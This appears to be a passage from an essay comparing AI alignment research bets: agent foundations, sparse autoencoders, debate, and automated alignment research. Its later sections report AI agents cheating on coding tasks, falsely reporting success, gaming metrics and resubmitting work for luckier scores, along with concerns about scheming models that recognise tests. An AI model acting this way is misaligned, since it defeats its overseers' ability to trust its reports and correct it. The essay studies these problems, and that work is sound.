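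The agent foundations team stayed at MIRI until June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that the leaders who had sponsored the team had grown pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Their judgment was about how much time was left, so it is little evidence about whether the theory is sound. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. These judgments could both be right, because the team's ideas could be good and still take too long to be useful.

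The programme was cheap, since MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million in 2016. Its proofs posed no danger, and other mathematicians could check them. But a correct proof may not help align a real system, and MIRI and its reviewers had no agreed way to find out whether these proofs would help.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to describe the model's internal state as a small number of recognisable concepts. It converts a list of the model's internal numbers, x, into a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from f. A common form of training minimises

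‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using more entries. Supporters hoped that each entry would correspond to something a person could name, and that researchers could then look for dangerous intentions inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When the company strengthened that entry, the model brought up the bridge constantly.

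In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. They expected a detector built on an SAE's readable entries to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They compared it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers fitted to labelled examples. The probe was more accurate and needed less computation. The group decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment".

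Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods on other tasks, such as detecting poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* recounts how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. Their negative result is more convincing because they hoped for the opposite. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

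These experiments come close to a decisive test of whether current SAEs are the best way to detect something researchers already know about. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of its target, so it might still reveal a problem that nobody thought to label. Researchers can test this by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking colleagues to find it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, using SAEs among other methods, but ordinary semantic search also proved a good substitute for SAEs. Such tests can show which methods find planted aims, though aims that arise naturally may be harder to find.

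### Debate as a method of oversight

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges. Two systems argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person chooses the winner. The proposal depends on it being harder to defend a lie than to expose one, so that the honest side should win if both debaters are skilled. The debaters can narrow the argument to a single disputed step, so the judge does not have to check all of it.

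In the first experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of each MNIST digit identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

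Experimenters can run these tests cheaply and safely, and can score them because they already know the right answers. It is unclear whether debate would work on questions that nobody can answer independently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving also co-wrote, lists two problems with using debate to judge whether an AI system is safe. The first is that some of the smaller questions a debate produces will still be hard enough that experts disagree. The second is that debate treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

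The table separates what researchers have tested in each bet from what they have not.

| Bet | Claim tested | Claim still open | What a decisive test of the open claim lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human judgments can make a language model behave better | Good behaviour will last when people cannot evaluate the work | A failure that people would survive |
| Agent foundations | The theorems are correct | The theorems help to align real systems | Agreement on what would count as help |
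| SAEs | They detect known problems better than simple methods, which current ones mostly did not | They reveal unknown problems in real models | A way to know what they missed |
| Debate | It helps judges on questions with known answers | It helps on questions nobody can check | Agreement that the known cases are similar enough |

### Undetected errors and faulty aggregation

Irving and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl and Jacob Pfau, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. At every step, someone estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, and developers deploy the agent if that probability is high enough. Irving and his colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and ask how the estimate could still be badly wrong.

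A single study could contain an error that nobody notices. Developers must rely on safe substitutes for deployment, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer about the new agent from the results. That judgment is one of the paper's fuzzy tasks, and people may get it wrong without noticing. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

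Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how agents behave, and all will clear the agent if that assumption is false. If the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is also about 10 per cent. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions, and human reviewers may not know which ones.

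Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in alignment the later experiment could be the deployment of a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29 per cent. They worry that such errors will become harder to find as agents take on work that people struggle to check.

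*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a small real example from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. As Bowkis and his colleagues would expect, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. But the team caught it later by reading the logs.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

Some alignment failures are already easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about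 half an hour, and the agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these improvements over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

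For every failure, the top method improved results on another test the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always improved behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Using several tests mattered because agents that trained against only one did not find a method that worked more widely.

The group also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the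 agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a fairer comparison, 30 runs began with a researcher's idea and 30 let the agents choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. On problems with a good test and attempts that took few resources, the agents apparently needed little human research taste.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

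In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is a small version of the plan that Bowkis and his colleagues examine, in which one system helps to align a stronger one.

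### Replies on both sides

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues when they explain that their own result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The papers differ mainly in emphasis, on how much alignment work researchers can turn into problems with a good test.

An optimist can answer that researchers can measure more and more of alignment. Deception, for example, became testable only once language models were good enough to deceive. Researchers can also build stand-ins for problems they cannot test directly. In one, a weak model supplies imperfect labels to train a stronger model, much as people might have to supervise a system more capable than they are. If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a strong model that scores 79.4 with the weak model's labels recovers 0.97 of the gap.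 Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that AI agents reached 0.97 on a chat dataset for about $18,000.

Bowkis and his colleagues can reply that the experimenters had the correct labels and so could calculate the score. Nobody will have those labels when people supervise a system beyond their understanding. A model that recognises tests could also pass a hundred of them and still behave differently afterwards, in which case all hundred results would be unreliable for the same reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They add that harder failures may appear only in agents that work for days, so each experiment would take longer and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

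Christiano's partial answer is that almost all the arguments against methods like RLHF apply only above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. If the margin is wide, developers could get a lot of help from well-tested systems before the difficult cases arrive. But they would still have to recognise when they were leaving the range where their tests work, which is one of the judgments Bowkis and his colleagues think people might get wrong.

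Experiments could narrow this disagreement without putting anyone at risk. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help with questions that experts can answer, to see which oversight methods improve their judgment. They also suggest having one team plant errors in a set of research papers while another looks for them. The group's warning would look weaker if reviewers kept finding the errors as the agents planting them improved, but if reviewers started to miss serious ones, developers would have good reason not to rely on such reviews. Neither result would show what happens when an argument is too difficult for any person to follow.

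Some capabilities bets also lack an agreed test, as the disputes over world models and neural-symbolic hybrids show. Companies can keep selling their existing systems while those disputes remain unresolved, and if a bet fails, its investors lose money. But companies cannot put off judging whether a new system is safe, because they have to decide whether to deploy it.
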